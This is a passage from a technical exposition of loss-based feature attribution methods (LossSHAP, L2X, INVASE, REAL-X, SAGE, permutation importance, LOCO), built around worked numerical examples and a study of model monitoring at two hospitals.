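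This interpretation is visual, and nobody knows what the correct heatmap for that four would be. Covert and colleagues supported it with numerical tests that insert or delete pixels in order of their scores, but such tests tend to favour explanations that use the same rule for removing pixels. The zero scores for blank pixels are more certain because they follow from the arithmetic and would appear for any network.

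### Monitoring a hospital model

A feature's score on a single example varies with noise in the label, but its scores across thousands of examples can reveal a change that no single score would. Lundberg and colleagues used such scores to look for faults in a trained model. The model predicted how long a patient would spend in the operating room from 2,185 features, such as diagnosis codes, location and the text of clinical notes. The data covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals over four years. They trained the model on the first year and ran it on the next three to simulate its use in a hospital.

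They deliberately introduced one error, swapping the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. This is the kind of mistake that can happen when someone edits a data pipeline. The codes are inputs to the model, and the recorded durations stayed correct. The swap didn't noticeably change the model's overall error, because those two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures.

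In the plot for the room 6 feature, the scores clearly jumped from below zero to above it at the point of the swap. These plots record the loss without the minus sign, so a helpful feature appears below zero and a harmful one above. A plot of the feature's effect on the predictions would have shown much less, since the model still adjusted its forecast in the same way for every procedure coded as room 6. Monitoring the inputs might not have helped either because, as Lundberg and colleagues point out, swapping the names of two equally busy rooms leaves the statistics of the inputs unchanged.

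The plots also turned up two problems that nobody had planted:

- Soon after the simulated launch, the loss due to the general anaesthesia feature spiked. At one hospital, a temporary configuration fault had broken the link between two parts of the record system, and the field for the type of anaesthesia stayed blank when it should have read "general".
- A feature marking operations for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, reduced the loss at first, then became less and less useful, and by the end was increasing it. The data were correct, but the operation had become quicker. The hospital had adopted new catheters and brought in specialised technologists, so the model's forecasts for it were out of date.

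Lundberg and colleagues checked the second trend by comparing these operations among the first 30,000 procedures after training with those among the last 60,000. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 5.4 \times 10^{-19}$).

The two unplanned discoveries are more persuasive than the detection of the planted error, because the researchers knew where to look for that error. But three successes on one dataset don't establish how often such plots would mislead. A model with 2,185 features has one plot for each, and some will show jumps by chance. A hospital relying on these plots would need a rule for which jumps to investigate and an estimate of how many would be false alarms.

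It would also need the labels to arrive quickly. The duration of an operation is known the same day, but another model in the same paper predicts whether a patient's kidneys will fail within four years, so the full set of labels for monitoring it would arrive four years late. Some labels never arrive. For example, a lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, so it can't compute a loss score for that decision.

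### Wrong label or wrong feature

To find examples that may be mislabelled, sorting them by their loss takes less computation than looking for large negative scores. The scores on an example add up to the loss of the average prediction minus the loss of the full prediction, so their total can be calculated without any attribution. The individual scores show which features move the prediction away from the label, which can help a person checking the record.

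A wrong label can also distort an average of many scores, especially if the model is confident. Suppose a classifier gives a class a probability of 0.5 on average and 0.999 with all the features. If the label is that class, the features' scores sum to $\ln(0.999/0.5) = 0.69$. If someone recorded the other class by mistake, the scores sum to $\ln(0.001/0.5) = -6.21$, so one wrong label cancels out about nine correct ones. Scores under squared error have no limit either. At $(1, 1)$ in the running example, a label of 3 mistyped as 30 would raise the scores from 6 and 3 to 114 and 57.

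The scores can't show that the label is wrong. Suppose a record in the running example has the input $(1, 1)$ and the label −3, which can't both be correct. The correct label might be 3, with the minus sign entered by mistake. Or the label might be right and the true value of $x_1$ might be −1. The scores depend only on the recorded values, so they are −18 and −9 in either case.

More data doesn't always show whether the feature or the label is wrong. If a faulty sensor reversed the sign of $x_1$ in every record for a month, the average score of $X_1$ would fall from 4 to −12, while that of $X_2$ would stay at −1. The averages would be the same if the sensor worked but a programming error reversed the sign of every label. $X_1$ is the only feature that helps to predict the label, so anything that breaks the connection between them changes its score.

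Faulty labels are easier to tell apart from a faulty feature when the model has several useful features. If the features are independent and the model adds up their contributions, a fault in one feature changes only that feature's average score under squared error, but reversed labels lower the scores of all the useful features. In the hospital data, a sudden change in the room 6 feature alone would point to the room codes, and a simultaneous change across many unrelated features would point to the recorded durations. Even then, the plots only narrow down where to look. Lundberg and colleagues learned about the broken link and the new catheters by going back to the hospital.

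## Expected loss over the labels an input could have

In the medical example, a positive test scored 1.61 for an ill patient and −0.59 for a healthy one, even though the model used the test perfectly for both. Half of the patients who test positive are ill, so the two scores average 0.51. That average is the same for every patient who tests positive, whatever their recorded outcome.

The expected-loss target does this averaging. It is minus the loss on one input, averaged over the labels that input could have:

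$$v_x(S) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(x_S), Y) \mid X = x\big].$$

Expected loss holds the input fixed and averages the loss over the labels that are possible given the whole input, even when $S$ contains only a few features. The Shapley value of an average is the average of the Shapley values, so a feature's expected-loss score is its prediction-loss score averaged over those labels.

The output-loss target compares the subset prediction with the full model's output instead of a label:

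$$w_x(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), f(x)).$$

It needs no labels, and it is highest when the features in $S$ are enough to reproduce the output.

### Distance from the truth and distance from the model

With squared error, the averaging has a simple result. Let $m(x)$ be the true average label for the input $x$. The error $F(x_S) - Y$ is the sum of $F(x_S) - m(x)$ and $m(x) - Y$. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the labels average $m(x)$. That leaves

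$$v_x(S) = -\big(F(x_S) - m(x)\big)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X = x).$$

The variance of the label is the same for every $S$, so it cancels out of the scores. The expected-loss target measures the distance from $F(x_S)$ to the true average label, whereas the output-loss target, $-(F(x_S) - f(x))^2$, uses the distance to the model's output $f(x)$.

For a classifier with cross entropy, let $p_k$ be the true probability of label $k$ given the whole input. Then

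$$v_x(S) = \sum_k p_k \ln F_k(x_S) = -\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{F_k(x_S)} + \sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The sum containing the ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the subset prediction from the true probabilities. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities over labels drawn from the true distribution. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The last sum doesn't depend on $S$.

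The output-loss target for a classifier is $\sum_k f_k(x) \ln F_k(x_S)$. This is the expected-loss target with the model's probabilities in place of the true ones, so the two targets are equal if the model is optimal. With squared error, the targets for an optimal model differ only by the variance of the label. The scores agree in both cases, whatever the removal rule. Covert and colleagues add that, with conditional removal, an optimal classifier's subset prediction is the true distribution of the label given the known features.

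Suppose a feature raises the predicted probability of label 1 from 0.5 to 0.8. The gain is $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470$ nats if the label is 1 and $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.916$ nats if it is 0. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) If 0.8 is the true probability, the average gain is

$$0.8 \times 0.470 - 0.2 \times 0.916 = 0.193.$$

If the true probability is only 0.5, the average is −0.223, because the feature has made the model overconfident. The average is zero when the true probability is about 0.66. The output-loss target gives 0.193 whatever the true probability is, because it uses the model's 0.8 as the true probability.

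### The running example under both targets

In the running example, the true average label at both $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ is 2, and the variance of the label is 1. The model outputs 3 at the first input and 1 at the second.

| | Expected loss at $(1, 1)$ | Output loss at $(1, 1)$ | Expected loss at $(1, -1)$ | Output loss at $(1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, no features known | −5 | −9 | −5 | −1 |
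| Target, $X_1$ known | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Target, $X_2$ known | −2 | −4 | −10 | −4 |
| Target, both known | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of $X_1$ | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Shapley value of $X_2$ | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |

The expected-loss score of $X_2$ at $(1, 1)$ is positive, although $X_2$ carries no information about the label. The credit comes from the order in which $x_2$ is added first, where it moves the prediction from 0 to 1. This is closer to the true average of 2, but only because $x_2$ has the same sign as $x_1$ at this input. Adding $x_2$ after $x_1$ always moves the prediction one unit away from the true average. Single-feature removal measures only that step, so it gives $X_2$ a score of −1 at both inputs.

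Single-feature removal is also affected by a coincidence at $(1, 1)$, where it gives the useful feature $X_1$ a score of zero. The prediction is 1 with $x_2$ alone and 3 with both features, and each prediction is one unit from 2.

Because the model is additive, the formula from the previous section still applies, with $m(x)$ or $f(x)$ in place of the recorded label. Each feature's prediction score is multiplied by $2m(x) - f(x) - b$ for the expected-loss target and by $f(x) - b$ for the output-loss target, where $b$ is the average prediction. At $(1, 1)$ the model overshoots, with $f(x) = 3$ and $m(x) = 2$, so the features score much higher on the output-loss target than on the expected-loss target. At $(1, -1)$ the two multipliers swap, so the expected-loss multiplier is the larger one.

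An output-loss score of 3 for $X_2$ means that a person needs $x_2$ to reproduce the model's output. It does not mean that $X_2$ improves the forecast. With the optimal model, $2x_1$, both targets give $X_1$ a score of 4 and $X_2$ a score of 0 at every input.

### Selecting features with two networks

INVASE uses the expected-loss target, and L2X and REAL-X use the output-loss target. All three look for a small set of features that gives the target a high value, rather than scoring every feature. Each uses a selector network that reads the whole input and picks features, and a predictor network that tries to give the right answer from those features alone.

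*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X. The user fixes the number of features, $k$. During training, the selector gives each feature a weight, and the program makes $k$ random draws according to the weights, so it keeps at most $k$ features. It replaces the others with zeros and passes the result to the predictor. Training adjusts both networks to bring the predictor's output closer to the class probabilities of the model under examination. Gradient training can't handle a yes-or-no choice, so L2X uses a smooth approximation to the draws. After training, the selector explains a new input in a single pass by listing the $k$ features with the largest weights.

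Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal selector would choose, for each input, the set of features with the smallest average log loss over labels drawn from the model. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) similarly rewrites L2X's training objective as a lower bound on the likelihood of labels drawn from the fixed classifier.

INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) can select a different number of features for each input because it penalizes each selected feature instead of fixing the number. Its predictor learns from the recorded labels, not from another model's output. Yoon and colleagues also train a baseline network on all the features to make the selector's training less noisy. Covert and colleagues treat INVASE's own predictor as the model that INVASE explains.

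Chen and colleagues tested L2X on four synthetic datasets whose relevant features were known. In the first, the label depends on the product of two features, neither of which is informative alone. In the second it depends on a sum of squares, and in the third on a sum of curved functions. In the fourth, one feature decides which group of four others determines the label. L2X tied with SHAP and DeepLIFT (a method that traces a network's output back to its inputs) on the first dataset, and beat all the other methods on the third and fourth. Every method was nearly perfect on the second.

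The result on the fourth dataset is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show whether L2X found the switch. The measure was the median rank of the five relevant features for each input. A perfect method ranks them 1 to 5, with a median of 3. A method that ranks the other four first and puts the switch last, in tenth place, also gets a median of 3.

Chen and colleagues also ran two tests on real data. When they kept ten words of each film review and masked the rest, the classifier's prediction stayed the same for over 90% of the reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of a sample of 500 reviews. For images of the digits 3 and 8, keeping only four of the 49 patches left the prediction unchanged in 95.8% of cases.

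### How a selection can carry the answer

A selector trained together with its predictor receives the whole input, so it can compute the answer and encode it in its choice of features. In the running example, suppose the selector may reveal only one of the two features, and the predictor has to reproduce the model's output.

| Input | Output | Feature the selector reveals | What the predictor learns to answer |
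|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 3 | $x_1 = 1$ | 3 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 1 | $x_2 = -1$ | 1 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | −1 | $x_2 = 1$ | −1 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | −3 | $x_1 = -1$ | −3 |

The selector reveals $x_1$ when the two values agree and $x_2$ when they differ. The predictor can then infer both values from one, so the two networks together reproduce the model's output exactly. The selections are useless as an explanation, because for half the inputs the selector reveals the weaker feature, and the predictor outputs −1 when it receives $x_2 = 1$, although $x_2 = 1$ raises the model's output. If predictions used only the revealed value, and not which feature was selected, these selections would give an average squared error of 2.5, while always revealing $x_1$ would give an error of 1.

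Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this behaviour in practice. They trained L2X to reveal one pixel of each handwritten digit, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. A single pixel's value doesn't contain that much information, but the selector can encode which of the ten digits it saw by choosing among 784 positions. They also prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector reveals at most one feature. When the label is uncertain, the choice of features can also encode the probability of each label.

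The same mechanism explains why a switch feature tends to be missing from explanations. If the selector reveals one group of features when the switch is on and another when it is off, the predictor can infer the switch from the group it receives. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Heart imaging might best predict a patient's risk of death when the troponin level is abnormal, and a chest X-ray when it is normal. An explanation that listed only the relevant scan would omit troponin, even though the troponin level determines which scan is relevant.

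REAL-X addresses this problem by training the two networks separately. The predictor trains on inputs where a coin flip decides whether to remove each feature, so the pattern of missing features carries no information. The selector then has to find features whose values are informative to that predictor. In the running example, the predictor would learn to answer $2x_1$ or $x_2$, and the selector would do best by always revealing $x_1$. The training labels can come from the data or from the model under examination, so REAL-X can be used to explain either one.

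Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model, EVAL-X, on randomly masked inputs and used it to evaluate every method's selections, to find out how much of each method's accuracy was real. They also built BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X, to check that separate training made the difference. They used three versions of a synthetic dataset with eleven features, one of which was a switch.

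| | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: how often the method selects the switch | 24–62% | 38–47% | 25–35% | 100% |
| Synthetic: share of relevant features it selects | 79–81% | 80–86% | 76–85% | 94–98% |
| Synthetic: share of its selections that are irrelevant | 19–22% | 1–3% | 1–2% | 3–11% |
| Synthetic: accuracy according to EVAL-X | 68–77% | 67–79% | 69–79% | 69–79% |
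| Digits: accuracy of its own predictor | 96.0% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 93.8% |
| Digits: accuracy according to EVAL-X | 11.4% | 50.3% | 56.9% | 86.7% |

REAL-X always selected the switch, but it also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. L2X made some of its irrelevant selections because its $k$ was fixed. In two of the three versions it had to pick up to four features, and half of the inputs had only three relevant ones. The gains in accuracy on the synthetic data were small. The leak is much clearer on the digits, and the poor result for BASE-X suggests that joint training is the cause.

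EVAL-X favours REAL-X, though, because it is trained in exactly the same way as REAL-X's predictor, so REAL-X is in effect trained on the measure used to evaluate it. EVAL-X also almost never sees an image with one visible pixel in training, since coin flips leave about half of the 784 visible. Its 11.4% for L2X therefore partly reflects how it responds to an unfamiliar kind of input. This makes the exact figures less reliable, but L2X's selections are still poor, since a single pixel can't identify a digit.

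A test with radiologists avoids both problems. Two of them ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

### Explanations that favour one class

Information about the label can also leak without a selector network. SHAP, LIME and many other methods explain the score of one chosen class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this choice can make the class look more likely than it is.

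Suppose the only features are two symptoms, A and B, and illness and health are equally likely before either symptom is known. Symptom A alone raises the probability of illness to 0.8, symptom B alone lowers it to 0.2, and together they leave it at 0.5. If the patient turns out to be ill and we explain that label, A scores 0.3 and B scores −0.3. A reader shown only the top feature would see A and put the probability of illness at 0.8. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the top feature is B, and the reader would put the probability of health at 0.8. Either way, the reader would think the recorded label 80% likely, although the two symptoms together make it only 50% likely.

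Jethani and colleagues give the example of a discharge summary containing the words "denies chest pain". The patient's chance of returning to hospital might be 55%, but without the word "denies" it could look like 80%.

They prove that explanations that don't depend on the recorded label can't leak it on average. An explanation of the model's predicted class meets that condition, since the prediction is a function of the input, but it can still exaggerate that class for particular inputs. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%, and a busy clinician reads only the passages that support that prediction. The clinician could miss signs that point the other way, some of which might affect treatment.

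They propose an alternative, SHAP-KL, which computes Shapley values for the output-loss target, using a surrogate network in place of the original model. This accounts for all the classes at once. They tested it on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and discharge summaries by revealing each input's highest-scoring features to the surrogate, a few more at a time, and measuring how well the surrogate predicted the label.

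For many of the class-specific methods, when they explained the true label, the surrogate predicted that label better from a few features they selected than from the full input. Either leakage or a surrogate that works better on short inputs could explain this. SHAP-KL helps separate the two causes because it can't leak on average. Its curves rose only slightly above the full-input level, and only on the discharge summaries, so most of the other methods' excess probably came from leakage.

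The advantage is much less clear when the other methods explain the predicted class, as users normally would. The best scores on the electrocardiograms were −0.068 for REAL-X and −0.069 for Grad-CAM, a class-specific method for images. On the retinal photographs, SHAP-KL and ordinary SHAP scored almost the same, at −1.596 and −1.598, and a faster version of SHAP-KL did best, at −1.400. On the discharge summaries, LIME and a variant of SHAP scored slightly higher than SHAP-KL. These results give little reason to stop explaining the predicted class, although the proof of leakage is a good reason not to explain the true label.

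Scoring all the classes together can also hide conflicting evidence. In the two-symptom example, each symptom's expected-loss score is exactly zero, because adding it first raises the expected loss as much as adding it second lowers it. Two uninformative symptoms would get the same scores, but a doctor would want to know that this patient has strong evidence on both sides. If B were weaker and only halved the odds of illness, A would score 0.12 and B −0.06, even though the model is optimal and B is real evidence. Class-specific scores show the conflict, as long as the reader sees the negative ones too.

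Jethani and colleagues also recommend class-specific explanations when the class of interest is the same for every input. For example, a chemist who wants molecules that stop a bacterium from growing needs to know what raises the probability of that one outcome.

### Finding the label distribution

Computing the expected-loss target requires the probability of each label an input could have, but most datasets record one label per input. The running example has only four possible inputs, so a large dataset would contain many labels for each. The hospital data from the previous section has 2,185 features, so the same input would rarely appear twice.

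INVASE avoids this by never computing the target for a single input. Its selector is trained with one recorded label per example but takes only the input. If two similar patients had different outcomes, the selector can't fit each one separately, so it learns to select features that do well on average. How widely it averages depends on which patients the network treats as similar.

The other approach is to estimate the distribution with a second model. With squared error, computing the scores requires only an estimate of the true average label, $m(x)$. If that estimate is too high by $\delta$, the target gains the term $2\delta F(x_S)$, so each feature's score changes by $2\delta$ times its score under the prediction target. At $(1, 1)$ in the running example, an estimate of 2.5 instead of 2 would double the scores from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2.

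The second model also has to make different mistakes from the first. If it had learned the same spurious weight on $X_2$, it would estimate the average label at $(1, 1)$ as 3, and the expected-loss scores would equal the output-loss scores, 6 and 3. Using the first model as the source of labels always gives the output-loss scores. A second model trained on the same small sample might come close to them, so it is safer to train it on fresh data.

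### Attributing uncertainty to features

A user may want to know which features make a prediction more or less certain. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Shapley value to measure each feature's contribution to the conditional entropy of an individual output. Entropy is the probability-weighted average of $-\ln p$ over the possible labels, where $p$ is each label's probability. It is 0.693 nats when two labels are equally likely, 0.500 when their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and zero when one label is certain.

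A fall in entropy can differ from a gain in expected loss, even if the model's final probability is correct.

| Probability of label 1, before and after adding a feature | Gain in the expected-loss target | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.223 | −0.193 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.832 | 0 |

In the second row, the feature improves the forecast by correctly making it less certain. In the third row, it reverses the forecast without changing the uncertainty. The middle column shows what makes the forecast good, but explaining why a model is uncertain about a patient requires the last column.

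Watson and colleagues list several uses for such scores, including deciding which missing measurement to obtain next and detecting when new data no longer resemble the old. They also give statistical tests for the scores, and these tests control the error rate in finite samples. Koenen and colleagues, whose forecasts cover several outcomes at once, call this method InfoSHAP and describe it as closely related to their own.

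Like the output-loss target, entropy computed from a model's own probabilities doesn't account for whether those probabilities are correct. If a feature moves the predicted probability from 0.5 to 0.8 but the true probability is still 0.5, the entropy falls by 0.193 and the feature appears to reduce uncertainty. The expected-loss target gives the feature −0.223 because the change in prediction increases the expected loss.

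## Loss across a whole dataset

Averaging over a whole dataset avoids the problem of having only one recorded label per input, because the labels together represent those in the population. The dataset-loss target is

$$v(S) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(X_S), Y)\big],$$

where the average covers both inputs and labels. It is minus the model's risk when it knows only the features in $S$. Covert and colleagues call the improvement over knowing nothing, $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$, the predictive power that the model gets from $S$.

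| Known features | Average squared error in the running example | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 4 |
| $X_2$ | 6 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 |

Adding $x_1$ lowers the squared error by four units and adding $x_2$ raises it by one, whether or not the other feature is known, so the model predicts best from $x_1$ alone. Single-feature removal and the Shapley value therefore both give $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_2$ a score of −1.

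Covert and colleagues distinguish this quantity from universal predictive power, the improvement that the best possible model could get from the features in $S$. In the running example, universal predictive power is 4 for $X_1$, 0 for $X_2$ and 4 for the two together. A useless feature can't have negative universal predictive power, because the best model ignores it. With conditional removal and an optimal model, both quantities equal the variance in the label that the features explain if the loss is squared error, or the mutual information between the features and the label if the loss is cross entropy.

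### Shuffling one column

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 with random forests, which are models made of many decision trees. A program measures the trained model's average loss, shuffles one feature's column in the data, and measures the loss again. Shuffling gives each row another row's value for that feature but leaves its label and other values unchanged. The feature's score is the increase in average loss. The program then restores the column and repeats the process for the next feature.

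In the running example, the average squared error before shuffling is 2. After shuffling $X_1$, the model outputs $2x_1' + x_2$, where $x_1'$ comes from another row, while the label is still $2x_1 + e$. The error has four independent parts, with mean squares of 4, 1, 4 and 1, so the loss rises to 10 and the score is 8. Shuffling $X_2$ leaves the loss at 2, so its score is 0.

Single-feature removal gave 4 and −1 for the same model and loss. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Supplementary Materials for Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* that removal and permutation importance differ in the order of two steps. Removal averages the predictions and then computes the loss, whereas permutation importance computes the loss of each prediction and then averages the losses. As with the two versions of LossSHAP, averaging the losses adds the variance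 of the predictions across the replacement values. That variance is 4 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$, so permutation importance gives 8 and 0.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that the ratio is exactly two for an optimal model under squared error, if the replacement values are likely given the other features. Halving the permutation scores would then make the two methods agree. Halving doesn't make them agree for the flawed model, where the permutation score is 0 and the other method's score is −1.

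The score for $X_2$ would be zero for any model. $X_2$ is independent of both $X_1$ and the label, so shuffling it doesn't change the distribution of the data or the expected loss. Permutation importance on new data therefore can't detect the harm from using pure noise, but it can detect a feature that is systematically misleading. If a faulty sensor reversed the sign of $x_1$ in every row, the loss would be 18 before shuffling and 10 after, for a score of −8.

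### Retraining without the feature

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) is another name for the feature ablation described earlier. A feature's score is the loss of the model retrained without it minus the loss of the full model, so $d$ features require training $d$ extra models.

Suppose there is enough data for each retrained model to be the best possible. Without $X_1$, the best model always predicts 0 and has a loss of 5. Without $X_2$, the best model predicts $2x_1$ and has a loss of 1. The flawed model has a loss of 2, so the LOCO scores are 3 for $X_1$ and −1 for $X_2$.

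The score of $X_1$ is 3 here, not 4, because the two methods compare the flawed model with different alternatives. When $x_1$ is removed, the flawed model still adds $x_2$ to its prediction, and its loss is 6. A retrained model learns to ignore $X_2$, so its loss is 5.

If the full model is optimal too, its loss is 1 and the scores are 4 and 0. The negative score for $X_2$ therefore came from the flawed model, and would disappear if that model were retrained on more data. A reader who sees only the −1 can't tell whether the feature is useless or this model uses a good feature badly. The reader could find out by comparing the two LOCO scores, but would need a better full model to do so.

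### Features that work together

Permutation importance and LOCO both change one feature at a time, so they have the problem with complementary features described earlier. Interpretable Machine Learning's *Shapley Additive Global Importance (SAGE)*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four independent features that each equal $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The label is

$$y = x_1 x_2 + x_3 + \text{noise},$$

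and the model has learned $x_1 x_2 + x_3$. The fourth feature does nothing.

The product $x_1x_2$ is useful only when the model has both factors. If $x_2$ is missing, the product averages to zero whatever $x_1$ is. Under squared error, $x_1$ and $x_2$ together reduce the loss by 1, and $x_3$ also reduces it by 1.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature removal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
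| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The total improvement is 2, but single-feature removal counts the product twice, because removing either factor destroys it. According to the slides, shuffling $x_2$ after $x_1$ does no further damage. The Shapley value splits the product's contribution equally between the two features.

(One slide instead draws the features from the whole range between −1 and 1. In that version $x_3$ explains three times as much variance as the product, so the two halves of the formula no longer contribute equally.)

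### How SAGE samples

SAGE estimates Shapley values for the dataset-loss target by sampling random feature orders. One round of Covert and colleagues' algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw one labelled example and a random order of the features.
2. Compute the loss of the model's average prediction on that example.
3. Reveal the first feature in the order. Fill in the others from $m$ randomly drawn records, average the $m$ predictions, and compute the loss of that average.
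4. Credit the feature with the fall in the loss.
5. Reveal the next feature and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model knows all of them.

A feature's score is its average credit over $n$ rounds. Suppose a round in the running example draws the input $(1,1)$ with the label 1, and the order is $X_2$, then $X_1$. The average prediction of 0 has a loss of 1. Revealing $x_2$ moves the prediction to 1 and the loss to 0, so $X_2$ gets a credit of 1. Revealing $x_1$ moves the prediction to 3 and the loss to 4, so $X_1$ gets −4. A single round is a poor estimate of the scores; here both credits have the opposite sign to the true scores, which are 4 for $X_1$ and −1 for $X_2$.

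The program therefore needs to know when to stop. The credits vary from round to round with some standard deviation $\sigma_i$, so the standard error of a score after $n$ rounds is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$. Covert and colleagues stop when the largest standard error is a small fraction $t$ of the gap between the highest and lowest scores:

$$\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}} < t\,\Big(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\Big).$$

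They suggest $t = 0.01$. In the running example, the credits have a variance of 24 for $X_1$ and 12 for $X_2$, if the filled-in averages are exact. The gap between the scores is 5, so the largest standard error has to fall below 0.05, which takes about 9,600 rounds for a model with only two features.

Each round also needs about $d \times m$ model runs. For handwritten digits, Covert and colleagues used images with 784 pixels and 128 fill-ins, which comes to about 100,000 runs per round. Averaging LossSHAP values over the dataset converges to the same scores, but took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs in their tests on three datasets. Part of the difference arises because they required each local explanation to be accurate by itself, which is unnecessary if only the average matters.

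Their algorithm usually fills in the missing values by marginal removal, although they define SAGE with conditional removal.

### Testing SAGE

Covert and colleagues compared SAGE with older methods on five datasets. They used boosted trees for bank marketing, bike rental and German credit data, logistic regression for types of breast cancer, and a small neural network for digits. Their main test was whether the sum of the scores for a set of features predicts how well a model can do with that set. They drew 5,000 random feature sets for each dataset (1,500 for the digits), trained a new model on each set, and correlated its performance with the sum.

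| Dataset | Features | Examples | SAGE | Permutation | LOCO | One feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 45,211 | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | 0.9779 | 0.9666 |
| Bike rental | 12 | 10,886 | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9651 | 0.9587 |
| German credit | 20 | 1,000 | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | 0.2621 | 0.9542 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 556 | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | −0.0371 | 0.8718 |
| Digits | 784 | 70,000 | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | −0.4536 | 0.4865 |

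The last column scores each feature by the performance of a model trained on that feature alone. SAGE came first on three datasets and second on the other two at predicting how well other feature sets would perform. But it never beat permutation importance, which takes much less computation, by more than 0.003. The test also favors scores that reflect universal predictive power, because it trains a new model for each feature set, whereas SAGE describes one fixed model.

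LOCO's failures are much larger. Removing one of 784 pixels and retraining barely changes the loss, so the scores mostly reflect random differences between training runs. The German credit data have just 20 features, but with only 100 test examples, small differences in loss are hard to measure.

The methods differed more in a second test on the digits, where Covert and colleagues retrained models on only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring pixels. SAGE was best at finding useful pixels, while scoring each pixel alone was best at finding useless ones, which most of the other methods failed to do.

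The breast cancer experiment used 50 genes, a few with known links to the disease and the rest chosen at random. The genes with known links got the highest SAGE scores. BCL11A, which is linked to a particularly aggressive form of the disease, came first, and BRCA1 and BRCA2 also ranked highly. This is reassuring, but a check against known genes can't show whether the scores of the unfamiliar ones are right.

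In the last test, Covert and colleagues used SAGE to find faults they had introduced into the bank data. They corrupted one feature at a time, by adding one to the month or changing the units of the call duration, and the model's accuracy fell each time. When the months were wrong, the SAGE score for month was much lower than in the clean validation data, and the change of units was also visible in the score for call duration. Someone could have noticed a problem from the drop in accuracy, then used the scores to find which column to check.

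### Scores that follow a data stream

A fault like this is easier to catch if the scores update as new data arrive. SAGE averages over a fixed dataset, so after a change it would mix old behaviour with new. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, run one round of the algorithm for each new example and blend its credits $\Delta_t(i)$ into the running scores:

$$\hat\phi_t(i) = (1 - \alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1}(i) + \alpha\,\Delta_t(i).$$

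With $\alpha = 0.01$, an example's influence halves about every 69 steps. A larger $\alpha$ follows changes faster but makes the scores noisier.

To measure iSAGE's error, Muschalik and colleagues built streams that switched abruptly between models with known SAGE scores. Its mean squared error ranged from 0.013 to 0.038 across the streams. Recomputing SAGE on a sliding window with the same number of model runs gave larger errors, from 0.061 to 0.462, because the window gives outdated examples the same weight as recent ones. The sliding-window estimates sometimes reached the new scores sooner, but they were much less accurate around the switch.

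They also simulated a water network with pressure sensors and trained a model to reconstruct the readings. After a sensor failed, the iSAGE scores made it easy to identify.

### Training data and new data

All of these methods can run on the model's training data or on data not used in training. The two choices can give opposite results for a feature that the model has overfitted to.

The flawed model in the running example could arise from four training examples, one for each input. Suppose the noise happens to equal $x_2$ in all four, which has a probability of 1 in 16. The labels are then $2x_1 + x_2$, and least squares fits the flawed model with a training loss of zero.

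| | $X_1$, training data | $X_2$, training data | $X_1$, new data | $X_2$, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Permutation importance | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The scores correctly show that $X_2$ helped the model fit those four training labels but doesn't help it predict any others. LOCO on training data is even less able to reveal the problem, because least squares never fits the training data worse when it gets an extra feature, so no feature can have a negative score.

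To estimate how much a feature will help the model in use, one should therefore compute the scores on held-out data. Covert and colleagues used the validation data to choose the models' settings and reserved the test data for measuring performance and importance. Training scores are still useful for comparison, since a feature whose score falls from 1 on training data to −1 on held-out data is a likely source of overfitting.

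### Importance in the population

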